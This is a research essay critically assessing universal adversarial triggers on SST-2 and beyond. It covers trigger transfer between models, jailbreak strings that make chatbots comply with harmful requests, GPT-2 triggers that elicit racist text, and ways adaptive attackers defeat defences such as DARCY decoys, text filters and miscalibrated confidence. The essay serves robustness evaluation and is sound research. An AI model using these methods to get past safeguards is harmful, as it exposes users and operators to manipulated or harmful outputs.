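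Dropping the neutral examples could make this worse. Raters would probably call an actor's name neutral when they see it alone, so the two-class version would leave out that example. The name would then appear in the training data only inside phrases that express an opinion.

The overlap also affects testing, because a short phrase such as "a good film" can occur in both the training and test sets even when the full sentences differ. A high score on ordinary reviews therefore partly reflects phrases the model has already seen with their labels.

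### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The best available estimate of label errors comes from the human baseline by Nangia and Bowman, in which the majority vote differed from the official label on 11 of 500 sentences, or 2.2%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. The annotators were split on all 11 sentences, so most were probably ambiguous rather than plainly mislabelled.

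Label errors are not unusual in benchmark test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets for images, text and audio.

Errors this rare can't explain the effect of a strong trigger. But ambiguous reviews may be easier to flip, since a classifier is likely to be less certain about them.

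### What recent models have already read

A small LSTM trained from scratch learns only from the training set, while a large language model is trained on much of the web, which may include SST-2's test sentences. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 11.0% of the test sentences, about 200, appear word for word in C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. The matches don't include labels, and many may come from pages that quote the original reviews.

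C4 is now an old collection. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that most of the benchmarks it checked overlap more with a larger, newer collection than with one from 2020. Developers can remove such overlaps, but they have little reason to remove them for a test they don't use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, and notes that its method misses paraphrases and translations.

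Models may also have seen examples of the task, with answers, during training. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) asked models to produce training examples for various tasks, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 series did so for SST-2. They also found eight examples of the task in the training data of Alpaca, an open model derived from Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca's accuracy on SST-2 was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's, but it improved more on another task for which they found no examples, so the eight examples may not explain the gain.

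*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines several contamination tests into one score. On SST-2, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.6%, while InstructLM-1.3B, which was trained on a filtered public dataset, scored 0%. The score is an index of contamination risk, so 67.6% does not mean that Qwen saw two thirds of the sentences in training.

Xu and colleagues then deliberately added SST-2 text to InstructLM's training data. Its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 94.6% when the text was added without labels, and to 94.9% with them. The size of the jump is hard to interpret because guessing between two classes of nearly equal size gives about 50%, so a model that scores 29% must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the task calls for, rather than from memorising reviews.

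None of these studies measured how contamination affects triggers, and it could make them more or less effective. A model that has memorized a review and its label might still classify the review correctly when a trigger is added, which would make the model look more robust than it is on new text. Triggers have also been published on the web since 2019, so a recent model's training data may include text that identifies "zoning tapping fiennes" as an attack. A fair test of such a model needs new triggers and preferably new reviews.

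### Sampling error

The development set contains 444 positive and 428 negative sentences, and a trigger usually applies to only one class. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ sentences, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 50% on the 444 positive sentences has a 95% margin of error of ±4.7 points. The margin shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, and is ±2.6 points at an accuracy of 8.6%. The test set is about twice as large, which reduces the margin at 50% to about ±3.2 points per class.

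These margins are small compared with the effect of a good trigger but large compared with many differences between attacks. In the experiments by Arockiaraj and colleagues, the gradient search left 38 of the 444 positive reviews correctly classified and the random search left 50, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin on that difference would be ±3.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

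Both triggers were tested on the same reviews, however, so a more sensitive comparison is to count the reviews that the classifier got right under one trigger but not the other. The difference would be convincing if the gradient search's trigger flipped 12 extra reviews and missed none that the other flipped, but not if it flipped 40 extra and missed 28. The two accuracy figures alone don't distinguish these cases, so papers that compare triggers should report the counts.

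The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. Arockiaraj and colleagues report two baseline classifiers for negative reviews, with ordinary accuracies of 89.3% and 82.5%. The original attack reduced the first's accuracy to 9.3% and the second's to 3.0%, a gap of about six points on the same task with the same method.

### Searching and scoring on the same sentences

A trigger will look stronger than it is if the attacker scores it on the sentences used to choose it. The search keeps whichever words do best on those sentences, and some words do well by luck. Arockiaraj and colleagues scored their triggers on the development set, which Wallace and colleagues used for their search, and for each variant of their method they reported the trigger that gave the lowest model accuracy.

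Suppose an attacker has 100 triggers that would each leave accuracy at 10% on an unlimited supply of positive reviews. On 444 reviews, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 100 results would be about 6.4% on average, even though all the triggers are equally effective. Real triggers tend to fail on the same reviews, so the lowest result probably understates accuracy by less than this.

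A bias of up to a few points can't make a harmless string appear to lower accuracy by 80 points, but it can affect which of two similar methods looks better. It also favours the method that tries more candidates. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring on the separate test set. GLUE withholds its test labels, which may tempt researchers to search for triggers and score them on the development set, but the original treebank includes labels for the same test sentences. An attacker can also search on training reviews and keep the development set for scoring.

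## Do triggers carry over to other models and tasks?

Most people who cite an SST-2 result don't use the classifier it came from. They assume that either the trigger itself or a lesson about which models are robust carries over to the system they do use. Researchers call this transfer, but the word covers three different claims, and people often cite evidence for the easiest as if it supported the others.

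| Kind of transfer | What changes | What an SST-2 result would then predict |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | the review | how the same classifier does on other reviews with the trigger in front |
| New models | the classifier | whether an attacker can fool a sentiment classifier without its weights |
| New tasks | the job the model does | how well a spam filter or a chatbot resists attack |

Triggers on SST-2 transfer to new inputs of the same kind. When Song and colleagues tested the original search, for example, accuracy was nearly the same on unseen reviews as on the reviews used in the search. For classifiers, "universal" means only that a trigger works across such inputs. Chatbot researchers sometimes use the word to mean that a trigger works on many models, so they can say their triggers are not universal even though the triggers work on many different requests.

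Transfer of a trigger to a new task is hard to define. "Zoning tapping fiennes" pushes a sentiment classifier toward "negative", a label that a spam filter doesn't have. A ranking of models by robustness could still carry over, if the models that best resist triggers on SST-2 also best resist attacks on other tasks. Wallace and colleagues did not test either possibility. For each task, they attacked models trained on the same data set, and they left triggers that work across data sets or tasks to future work.

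### Borrowed triggers in question answering

Wallace and colleagues report transfer between models for every task they consider, but their main SST-2 results test each trigger only on the model used to find it. Triggers transferred almost completely between their SNLI models. Results were more mixed on SQuAD, where they optimised triggers on the BiDAF model and tried them on three others. QANet has a different design, and the other two are versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that represents words using their characters. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the planted answer.

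| Question | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The triggers usually lost more than half of their strength on a new model, and some lost nearly all of it. The optimised words may contribute little to the remaining success. The answer "january 2014" alone worked on BiDAF 28.6% of the time, more often than the full trigger worked on QANet or the character version. "Why" questions give better evidence of transfer. For these, the answer alone almost never worked on BiDAF, yet the full trigger worked more often on the ELMo version than on BiDAF, the model it was designed for.

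An attacker can make a trigger work better on other models by searching for it on several models at once. When Wallace and colleagues used two BiDAF models trained from different random starting points, average success on the three other models rose from 15% to 21% for "who", "when" and "where" questions. Success on BiDAF itself fell from 46% to 39%, so the new triggers were less tailored to one model.

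The other way is to adjust the trigger using the target model's answers. Wallace and colleagues removed words from the "why" trigger while checking the ELMo version's answers, which raised the trigger's success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. This requires querying the model but not access to its weights or gradients. A test that only copies triggers from one model to another therefore underestimates what an attacker who can query the target could do.

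### Two sizes of GPT-2

The trigger that makes GPT-2 write racist text transferred much better. Wallace and colleagues optimised it on the 117-million-parameter version, where 63% of samples were explicitly racist. On the 345-million-parameter version, 58% were, and the text was more fluent. With 100 samples, the 63% has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the trigger may not have weakened.

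This was a favourable case for transfer, because OpenAI had trained both versions on the same web text, with the same vocabulary and basic design. The result is good evidence that a trigger can still work on a model of a different size, but weak evidence about models from different developers.

It was also a single trigger, which might have been unusually good. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, ran the same search many times with other targets. Their four topics were the shape of the earth, vaccine safety, climate change and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each topic, they searched with target sentences that supported a claim, opposed it or did both. They made 50 triggers for each of the twelve combinations of topic and stance, drew 20 samples of text per trigger, and labelled each sample by topic and opinion.

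The average trigger produced text on the right topic in 73% to 88% of samples for vaccines and climate change, but in only 6% to 19% for the shape of the earth and 17% to 50% for PizzaGate. The best trigger for each combination reached at least 50%, and 100% for vaccines and climate change. These best results are biased upward, because each is the highest of 50 scores and each score is based on only 20 samples. Some triggers also name their topic. One successful example contains "theories", "earth" and "spherical", so GPT-2 was partly continuing the subject the trigger gave it.

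Controlling the opinion was harder. Triggers about climate change tended to produce text that accepted human-caused warming even when the target sentences denied it, and triggers about vaccines produced text that leaned toward opposing them regardless of the targets. For the two fringe topics, the generated text matched the targets' opinions more closely but was often off topic. As with the triggers that Subhash and colleagues examined, success at steering GPT-2 toward a subject is little evidence of whether triggers can switch a classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

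### Chatbots that learned to refuse

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on small open chatbots also made other chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, comply with harmful requests. If strings transferred between models that easily, keeping a model's weights secret would offer little protection against them.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised three triggers for each source, meaning a model or group of models used in the search, because results can vary by chance from run to run. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

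They measure the change in attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful reply with the trigger minus the share without it. They count any decrease as zero. Subtracting the starting rate matters because some models often complied without the trigger. Koala-7B gave harmful replies to 32% of one set of requests with no trigger, and a raw success rate would have counted all of those as successes for the attack.

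Triggers optimised on the same models that Zou and colleagues had used worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average change was zero. Meade and colleagues then optimised triggers on the more resistant models, but these did not transfer consistently either. Triggers optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. By contrast, the GPT-2 trigger worked on both sizes of that model.

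I think the Llama2 result partly reflects weak triggers, not only a failure to transfer. Triggers optimised on the larger Llama2 model raised harmful replies on that model by only four percentage points, and two of the three triggers optimised on both sizes together had no effect on either. Triggers that hardly work on the models they were optimised on can't be expected to work on others. Vicuna was easy to attack directly, so the failures of its triggers on other models are better evidence that a strong trigger may not transfer.

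How well triggers worked depended heavily on how developers had trained the model to refuse. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two replies is better. Almost all borrowed triggers failed on these models, as did many triggers optimised directly on them. Models that had only been fine-tuned, which here means trained to copy example replies, were much easier to attack, and borrowed triggers worked on them more often.

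Ordinary safety tests did not reveal this gap. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama2 model on conversations that included replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests without triggers, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a Starling model trained with preference optimisation. Yet it lacked Llama2-7B-Chat's robustness and was highly vulnerable to triggers.

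An ordinary SST-2 classifier also learns to reproduce the labels in its training data and isn't trained to resist manipulation. If the comparison holds, its weakness to triggers is a poor guide to how vulnerable chat models trained with preference optimisation are. I am less sure of this than of the results, because refusing a request is a different problem from classifying a review's sentiment.

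The triggers did transfer to new inputs. Meade and colleagues optimised them on 25 requests, and for the four fine-tuned models they highlight, the triggers worked even better on 25 unseen requests from the same collection. The triggers also worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, though less well on one other set. All the requests were of similar length, so the triggers might work less well on longer ones.

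This evidence doesn't refute the 2023 results, and Meade and colleagues reproduced some of them, including transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used one search method with a limit of 24 hours per trigger, and they don't claim that no transferable trigger exists. Their evidence suggests that an attacker can't count on finding one.

### Reasoning models and irrelevant facts

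Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which might help them detect irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding short English sentences to mathematics problems. One was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." Another was advice about saving money, and a third was a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

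Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so the search used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same lineage as the main target, DeepSeek R1. Another model proposed additions to each problem, and a judge model compared V3's answer with the correct one. V3 answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems correctly before the attack. The search found additions that made it fail on 574 of these, or 35%. Of those altered problems, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer, a transfer rate of about 20%.

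People then checked the 114 problems that had misled R1. Only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those. These figures imply about 55 valid errors, which would put the rate of valid transfer closer to 10% than 20%. Most of the additions were also written for one specific problem each, so this part of the experiment does not test universal triggers.

Rajeev and colleagues took three successful trigger sentences that could follow any problem and tested them on 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without a trigger and 4.5% with them, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error. By the same measure, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs had an error rate of 8.0%, about 2.8 times its rate without a trigger.

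The attacker gets three chances in the combined figure, so if the baseline allows only one, even useless sentences would raise the error rate. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%. Both rates are almost exactly what Rajeev and colleagues observed, so the tripling by itself is not convincing evidence that the triggers work.

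The results for each sentence avoid this problem but show smaller effects. On R1, the advice about money multiplied errors by 1.7, and the suggested answer multiplied them by 2.0. The cat fact did not increase errors (a factor of 1.0), although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. At these error rates, a doubling on 225 problems adds only three or four failures per run.

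The suggested answer was the most effective of the three, and it isn't really irrelevant. It leaves the correct answer unchanged but points the model toward a particular number, much as "bad bad bad" points a sentiment classifier toward a negative label.

Triggers also made the models write more. The response was more than twice as long as the original for 16.2% of attacked problems on R1 and 9.9% on OpenAI's o1, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Longer responses cost more money even when the answer is right, and a test that counts only correct labels, as SST-2 does, would not measure this harm.

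### AdvGLUE scores since 2021

AdvGLUE, the collection of altered GLUE examples that people had checked, can be used to compare models over a longer period because its examples stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2021, BERT-large classified only 33.0% of its SST-2 sentences correctly, which is worse than guessing. ALBERT-XXLarge did best among the ordinary pretrained models, with 66.8%.

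Two later sources provide scores for newer models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the altered sentences with their originals. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on a wide range of safety and security tasks. Their AdvGLUE breakdown has five figures per model, and the fifth appears to be for SST-2 because the platform lists that task last.

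| Model | Reported | Preparation for the task | Accuracy on altered SST-2 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2021 | trained on SST-2 | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2021 | trained on SST-2 | 58.5% |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 2021 | trained on SST-2 | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2025 | prompt only | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2025 | prompt only | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | prompt only | 66.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2026 | prompt only | 67.6% |
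| GPT-5 | 2026 | prompt only | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 2026 | prompt only | 85.1% |

GPT-3.5 scores 14 points higher than GPT-5 in the table, so the scores do not show steady progress. The gap probably comes from differences in the studies' prompts, sentences or scoring rules rather than from the models themselves. The 2021 scores come from a hidden test set of 1,420 sentences, while later researchers who score models themselves have to use the much smaller public set. The percentages in the 2025 study are consistent with a sample of about 131 sentences, which gives GPT-3.5's score a margin of error of about six points.

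The effect of an attack is also hard to judge without the model's starting accuracy. GPT-3.5 fell from 100% on the original sentences to 86.3% on the altered ones, and Llama-3-8B fell from 61.8% to 42.0%. Llama lost about 20 points, but most of its errors were there before the attack. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 44.3% on the originals and 42.0% on the altered versions. That small drop could be mistaken for robustness, but both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

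A prompted model may also be much less accurate than one trained on SST-2, even before a trigger is added. With the simplest prompt in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, a Gemini model labelled 99% of negative reviews correctly but only 72% of positive ones. A trigger aimed at positive reviews would look effective against that model even if it did nothing, because the model already gets 28% of them wrong.

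A model may also score very low because it rarely gives usable answers. Deniz and colleagues found that one method of training a small model on a stronger model's outputs cut the small model's average adversarial score from 56.9 to 2.6. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model had this problem, though they attribute the drop to brittle decision boundaries.

The reliability of the labels limits how well the test can measure the highest-scoring models. Individual annotators agreed with the majority label on only 87% of the SST-2 examples that passed Wang and colleagues' checks, which is close to Gemini 3's score. An earlier version of *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that begins "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision". The original sentence appears to praise an "illuminating documentary", so a model that calls the new version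 negative may be classifying it more accurately than one that gives the original label.

### Why old examples understate a new attack

Even a perfect score on AdvGLUE would not show that a model is robust, because the attacks were not adapted to that model. The attackers made the automatic examples against BERT and RoBERTa and kept only those that fooled several such models. This process would have excluded an alteration that fools GPT-5 but not BERT.

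An attacker who targets a newer model can reuse each altered review that still works and search for a new alteration where the old one fails. Accuracy under this direct attack therefore can't be higher than accuracy on the old altered reviews, provided the new alterations are just as valid. AdvGLUE accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack, and may be far above it. The gain from shortening the "why" trigger on SQuAD shows how much a small adjustment can strengthen an attack.

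The limit applies only to the reviews in AdvGLUE, which are not a random sample. Reviews entered the automatic part of the collection because some alteration of them fooled several models, so they may be easier to attack than most. A new model could therefore do worse on AdvGLUE than it would under the same attacks on all of SST-2. Testing a model on these fixed examples still does not replace a new search for attacks.

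One response is to make new examples. AdvGLUE++ contains 38,054 of them, produced by five word-level attacks on Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE++ to measure how much accuracy compressed language models lose. But those three target models are now also old, and the same argument applies to models released since.

AdvGLUE also leaves universal triggers out, so its scores can't show whether one fixed string would work across reviews on GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

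### Whether robust models are robust everywhere

Even if no individual trigger transfers, SST-2 could help in choosing between models if those that are more robust on it also tend to be more robust elsewhere. Deniz and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their adversarial score averages AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, in which SST-2 is only one of several tasks. Across their models, that score has a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on text in unusual styles.

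This result gives SST-2 only limited support, because the second test also uses sentiment sentences, rewritten in Shakespearean or biblical English, for example, or with typing errors. The models also range from 0.8 billion parameters to the large commercial systems, and a weak model will do badly on both tests for reasons unrelated to attacks.

Jailbreak resistance is a better test of whether robustness carries over to a different task. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between adversarial and jailbreak scores is only 0.05, calculated from the published table. Claude 4.5 had the lowest adversarial score of the 20, at 61.6, but scored 98.5 against jailbreaks. Gemini 3 had the highest adversarial score, at 77.2, and scored 70.3 against jailbreaks.

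Twenty models, several of them closely related, are too few to rule out a moderate link. The true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.5. Selecting models by overall score can also hide a relation between two parts of that score. Still, nobody could have used the adversarial scores to pick the models in this group that best resist jailbreaks.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 have almost the same adversarial scores, at 71.6 and 70.3, but misleading questions affected them very differently in a 2026 study. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested both on questions about recent news, first in ordinary form and then with misleading errors added. All four models in the test scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. On the misleading ones, Grok 4 still answered 70% correctly, while GPT-5 fell to 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six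 options.

A more direct study would attack a few dozen models separately on SST-2 and on a task such as spam detection, with equal effort and with people checking the altered texts. It would also need to compare models with similar accuracy on unaltered texts, so that general ability alone could not produce the correlation.

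## Do defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of the classifiers in these experiments had no defence. Researchers have proposed several defences, which tend to do well against the attacks they were designed to stop. An adaptive attacker, who knows how a defence works and changes the attack to defeat it, is a harder test. Certified robustness holds against any attacker who stays within the stated limits, but on short reviews it covers very few changed words. Other defences come without a proof, so researchers can only test them against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

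### Filters for unusual text

A filter based on average word frequency would have difficulty detecting "zoning tapping fiennes", because it receives the trigger and the review together. Song and colleagues report an average of 14 occurrences for the trigger's words and 6,700 for ordinary ones. In a text with 17 ordinary words and these three, the mean is still about 5,700, a drop of 15% that would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between reviews.

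If the filter checked every run of three words instead, it would catch this trigger but might also flag genuine phrases such as "visually imaginative, thematically". An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it by including one common word in the trigger. If "the" occurs 30,000 times, a trigger made of "the" and two words that each occur 14 times has a mean frequency of about 10,000. A filter that checks only the rarest word stops this trick but flags reviews that mention an unfamiliar surname. The attacker can also remove rare words from the search vocabulary.

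Other filters flag improbable or ungrammatical wording, but they work less well against fluent triggers. Song and colleagues ran two online grammar checkers on their SST-2 triggers and on those from the original search. One found errors in 12.5% of the words in the fluent triggers and 15.6% in the original ones, and the second found 21.9% and 28.1%. Even gibberish mostly passes, because a string of unrelated words breaks few of the rules that a grammar checker tests. On SNLI, GPT-2 gave the fluent triggers a higher probability than the original text, so a filter based on GPT-2 would reject genuine sentences first. Howe and colleagues also tried a filter for improbable wording, and the BEAST attack got past it on a random sample of texts.

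Longer texts make a trigger easier to hide. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, attacked a fake-news detector that classified 75% of articles correctly. Adding three words to the end of each article cut the detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. They also asked 78 people to rate the articles' readability from 1 to 10. For 500-word articles, the trigger lowered the average rating only from 7.4 to 7.0.

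Four existing detectors performed poorly on SST-2. When the classifier was a small recurrent network, a detector based on the classifier's uncertainty caught 51.8% of the reviews with a trigger but also flagged 47.3% of the ordinary ones, which is only slightly better than flagging reviews at random.

### Decoys planted in the model

DARCY, the defence that Le and colleagues propose, uses the attacker's search against itself. The defender plants weaknesses in the classifier for the search to find, then watches for them. The method has three steps:

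1. Choose decoy words for each label. In one illustration, "queen gambit" is the decoy for "positive".
2. Add the decoy to some of the negative training texts, relabel those texts as positive, and train the classifier on them along with the ordinary data.
3. Train a second, smaller network to recognise texts with a decoy from the numbers in the classifier's last layer.

A trigger search looks for words that lower the loss, and the decoys are now among the words that lower it most. The search therefore tends to choose a decoy or a word with a similar effect, and the second network detects both. Preparation takes little computation. Choosing five decoys per label took about 14 seconds on a film-review data set with a vocabulary of 19,000 words.

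The table shows how often DARCY caught SST-2 texts that contained a trigger. In the columns marked "skips", the attacker ignored the 20 best candidates at each step of the search and chose from the rest.

| Classifier | One decoy, ordinary search | One decoy, search skips | Five decoys, ordinary search | Five decoys, search skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 99.9% | 39.6% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
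| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 19.6% | 99.3% | 71.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 89.4% |

Against the ordinary search, five decoys caught nearly all attacked reviews and falsely flagged 0.8% to 2.4% of ordinary ones. A single decoy was almost useless once the attacker skipped the obvious candidates. With BERT, it flagged attacked and ordinary reviews at the same rate, 1.6%.

Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew more about the defence. On two other data sets, an attacker who knew that decoys existed and built an imitation of the detector could avoid detection almost completely when DARCY used one decoy per label. With ten or more per label, DARCY still caught over 98% of attacks. But when the attacker could use the real detector during the search, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of decoys. Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Bypassing DARCY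 Defense* that triggers adapted to DARCY cut its detection rate on SST-2 from 100% to 8.2% for a convolutional network.

Average detection rates also make a defence against universal triggers look stronger than it is. Suppose a detector always catches four of an attacker's five triggers and never catches the fifth. Its average is 80%, but the attacker will use only the fifth, and anyone who copies it will succeed too. Le and colleagues average their results over several searches, so a rate of 89.4% could include a trigger that the detector usually misses.

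False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 reviews carry a trigger, a detector with the convolutional network's figures (99.3% caught, 2.4% false alarms) flags about 99 of them along with about 2,400 ordinary reviews, so only about 4% of the flagged reviews are attacks. The decoys are also a risk, because they are a backdoor installed by the defender. Anyone who learns the decoy words and can get past the detector has a working trigger without having to search for one.

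A simpler alternative is to run the trigger search on one's own classifier several times and train a detector on the results. On SST-2, this detector caught only 37% to 68% of texts with triggers from the ordinary search, compared with 87% to 100% on three other data sets. Le and colleagues think this is because SST-2 contains many more artefacts, so a few searches don't find all the kinds of trigger that work. If they are right, classifiers trained on SST-2 are unusually hard to defend by collecting known triggers.

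### Training on triggers

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds of it, which took about two hours in all. In each round, they searched for new triggers meant to make the current classifier label negative reviews as positive, put these triggers in front of training reviews, and trained the classifier for up to five more passes through the data.

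| Training | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus copies of 60% of them with triggers | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus copies of all of them with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

This test is better than one that reuses old triggers, because the search started again on each retrained classifier. But the attacker did not adapt in any other way and kept adding three words at the start of the review. The results also varied a lot between rounds, so an attacker who ran several searches and kept the best trigger would probably get better results than these.

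The percentages cover only the 428 negative reviews in the development set. The best variant raised the number classified correctly from 13 to 209 under attack, and from 353 to 359 without an attack. A classifier that had only become more likely to predict "negative" would also improve both numbers. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether this happened, so evaluations of defences against triggers that target one class should always report accuracy on the other class too.

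The classifier may also have learned to ignore the opening words. In the best variant, every training review began with a trigger, so the classifier could ignore the first three words without losing any evidence. The variants that kept the original reviews, where the opening words are part of the evidence, gained less. This difference is consistent with the classifier having learned to ignore the opening words, but doesn't prove it.

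Learning to ignore "zoning tapping fiennes" would improve a classifier, but the triggers in this experiment can express sentiment, as "wondrously radiant vitality" does. A classifier that learns to ignore such praise, or to treat it as a sign of a negative review, may misread a genuine review that opens with it.

A simple test would use pairs of reviews that differ only in their first three words. For example, "A complete triumph" and "A complete disaster" could both come before "from a director who has made films for thirty years". People would give the two reviews opposite labels, but a classifier that ignores the opening would give them the same one. A second test would be to search for new triggers in the middle or at the end of the review. The next table shows what each explanation predicts.

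| What the classifier learned | Pairs that differ in the opening | New triggers at the end | Ordinary positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| To resist triggers in general | still correct | mostly fail | no change |
| To disregard the opening words | same label for both | succeed | some errors where the opening matters |
| To answer "negative" more often | more errors on the positive one | fail more often | more errors |

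In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested a defence for question answering. They added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and retrained the BiDAF model on such examples. Its F1 score on attacked paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary ones barely changed. They then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. On this version, retraining raised the score only from 34.3 to 39.2. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers. Because they changed the position and the answers together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

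Howe and colleagues' classifiers, trained on attacks at the end of the text, had the same trouble with attacks at the start. The strength of the training attack also matters, and a defender who trains on weak triggers should not expect to stop strong ones. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted the weaker BEAST, but training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. After that training, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models and hardly fell on large ones.

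Robust training can also make a model more likely to miss changes in meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) trained BERT to keep its answer when synonyms replace words in a sentence, using MNLI, a task like SNLI but with more kinds of text. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. The paper also tested replacing single words with their opposites, which usually changes the correct label. After the training, BERT wrongly kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 56%, and RoBERTa did so 67% of the time, also up from 56%.

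BERT's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 84%, so a standard test would have missed the damage. Training the model on both kinds of change reduced the failure rate on opposites to 34%, but synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time. A fair test of a defence on SST-2 would also include changes that should alter the prediction.

### Spoiling the attacker's signal

A defence can also look strong because it hides the information that guides the attacker's search. Attacks often work by trying small changes and keeping those that lower the model's confidence. If the defence keeps that confidence nearly constant, the attacker can't tell which changes help, even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

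Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily this can happen. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing every score by a number $T$, the temperature, changes the probabilities but never the order of the labels:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the raw score of label $c$. Suppose a review scores 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". At the usual temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" is 88%. An attacker replaces a word, the "positive" score falls to 1, and the probability drops to 73%, so the change is worth keeping. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns the "positive" scores before and after the replacement into 200 and 100, and both probabilities round to 100%. The attacker sees no progress, even though the replacement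 brings the classifier as close to an error as it did at a temperature of 1.

Raina and colleagues tested this on three data sets: Rotten Tomatoes (the collection SST-2 was built from), tweets labelled by emotion, and AG News. The trends were the same on all three. The table gives accuracy under attack for DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes. PWWS is another attack that replaces words with synonyms. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.0% in every column, because the temperature doesn't change the predicted labels.

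| Attack | Ordinary model | Made overconfident | Overconfident, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

To correct for the model's overconfidence, the attacker chooses the temperature that best fits the model's probabilities to a set of labelled examples, and runs the attack on a copy that uses this temperature. The attacker then gives the altered texts to the original model. TextFooler's results return exactly to their starting level, so none of the gain of nearly 37 points was real.

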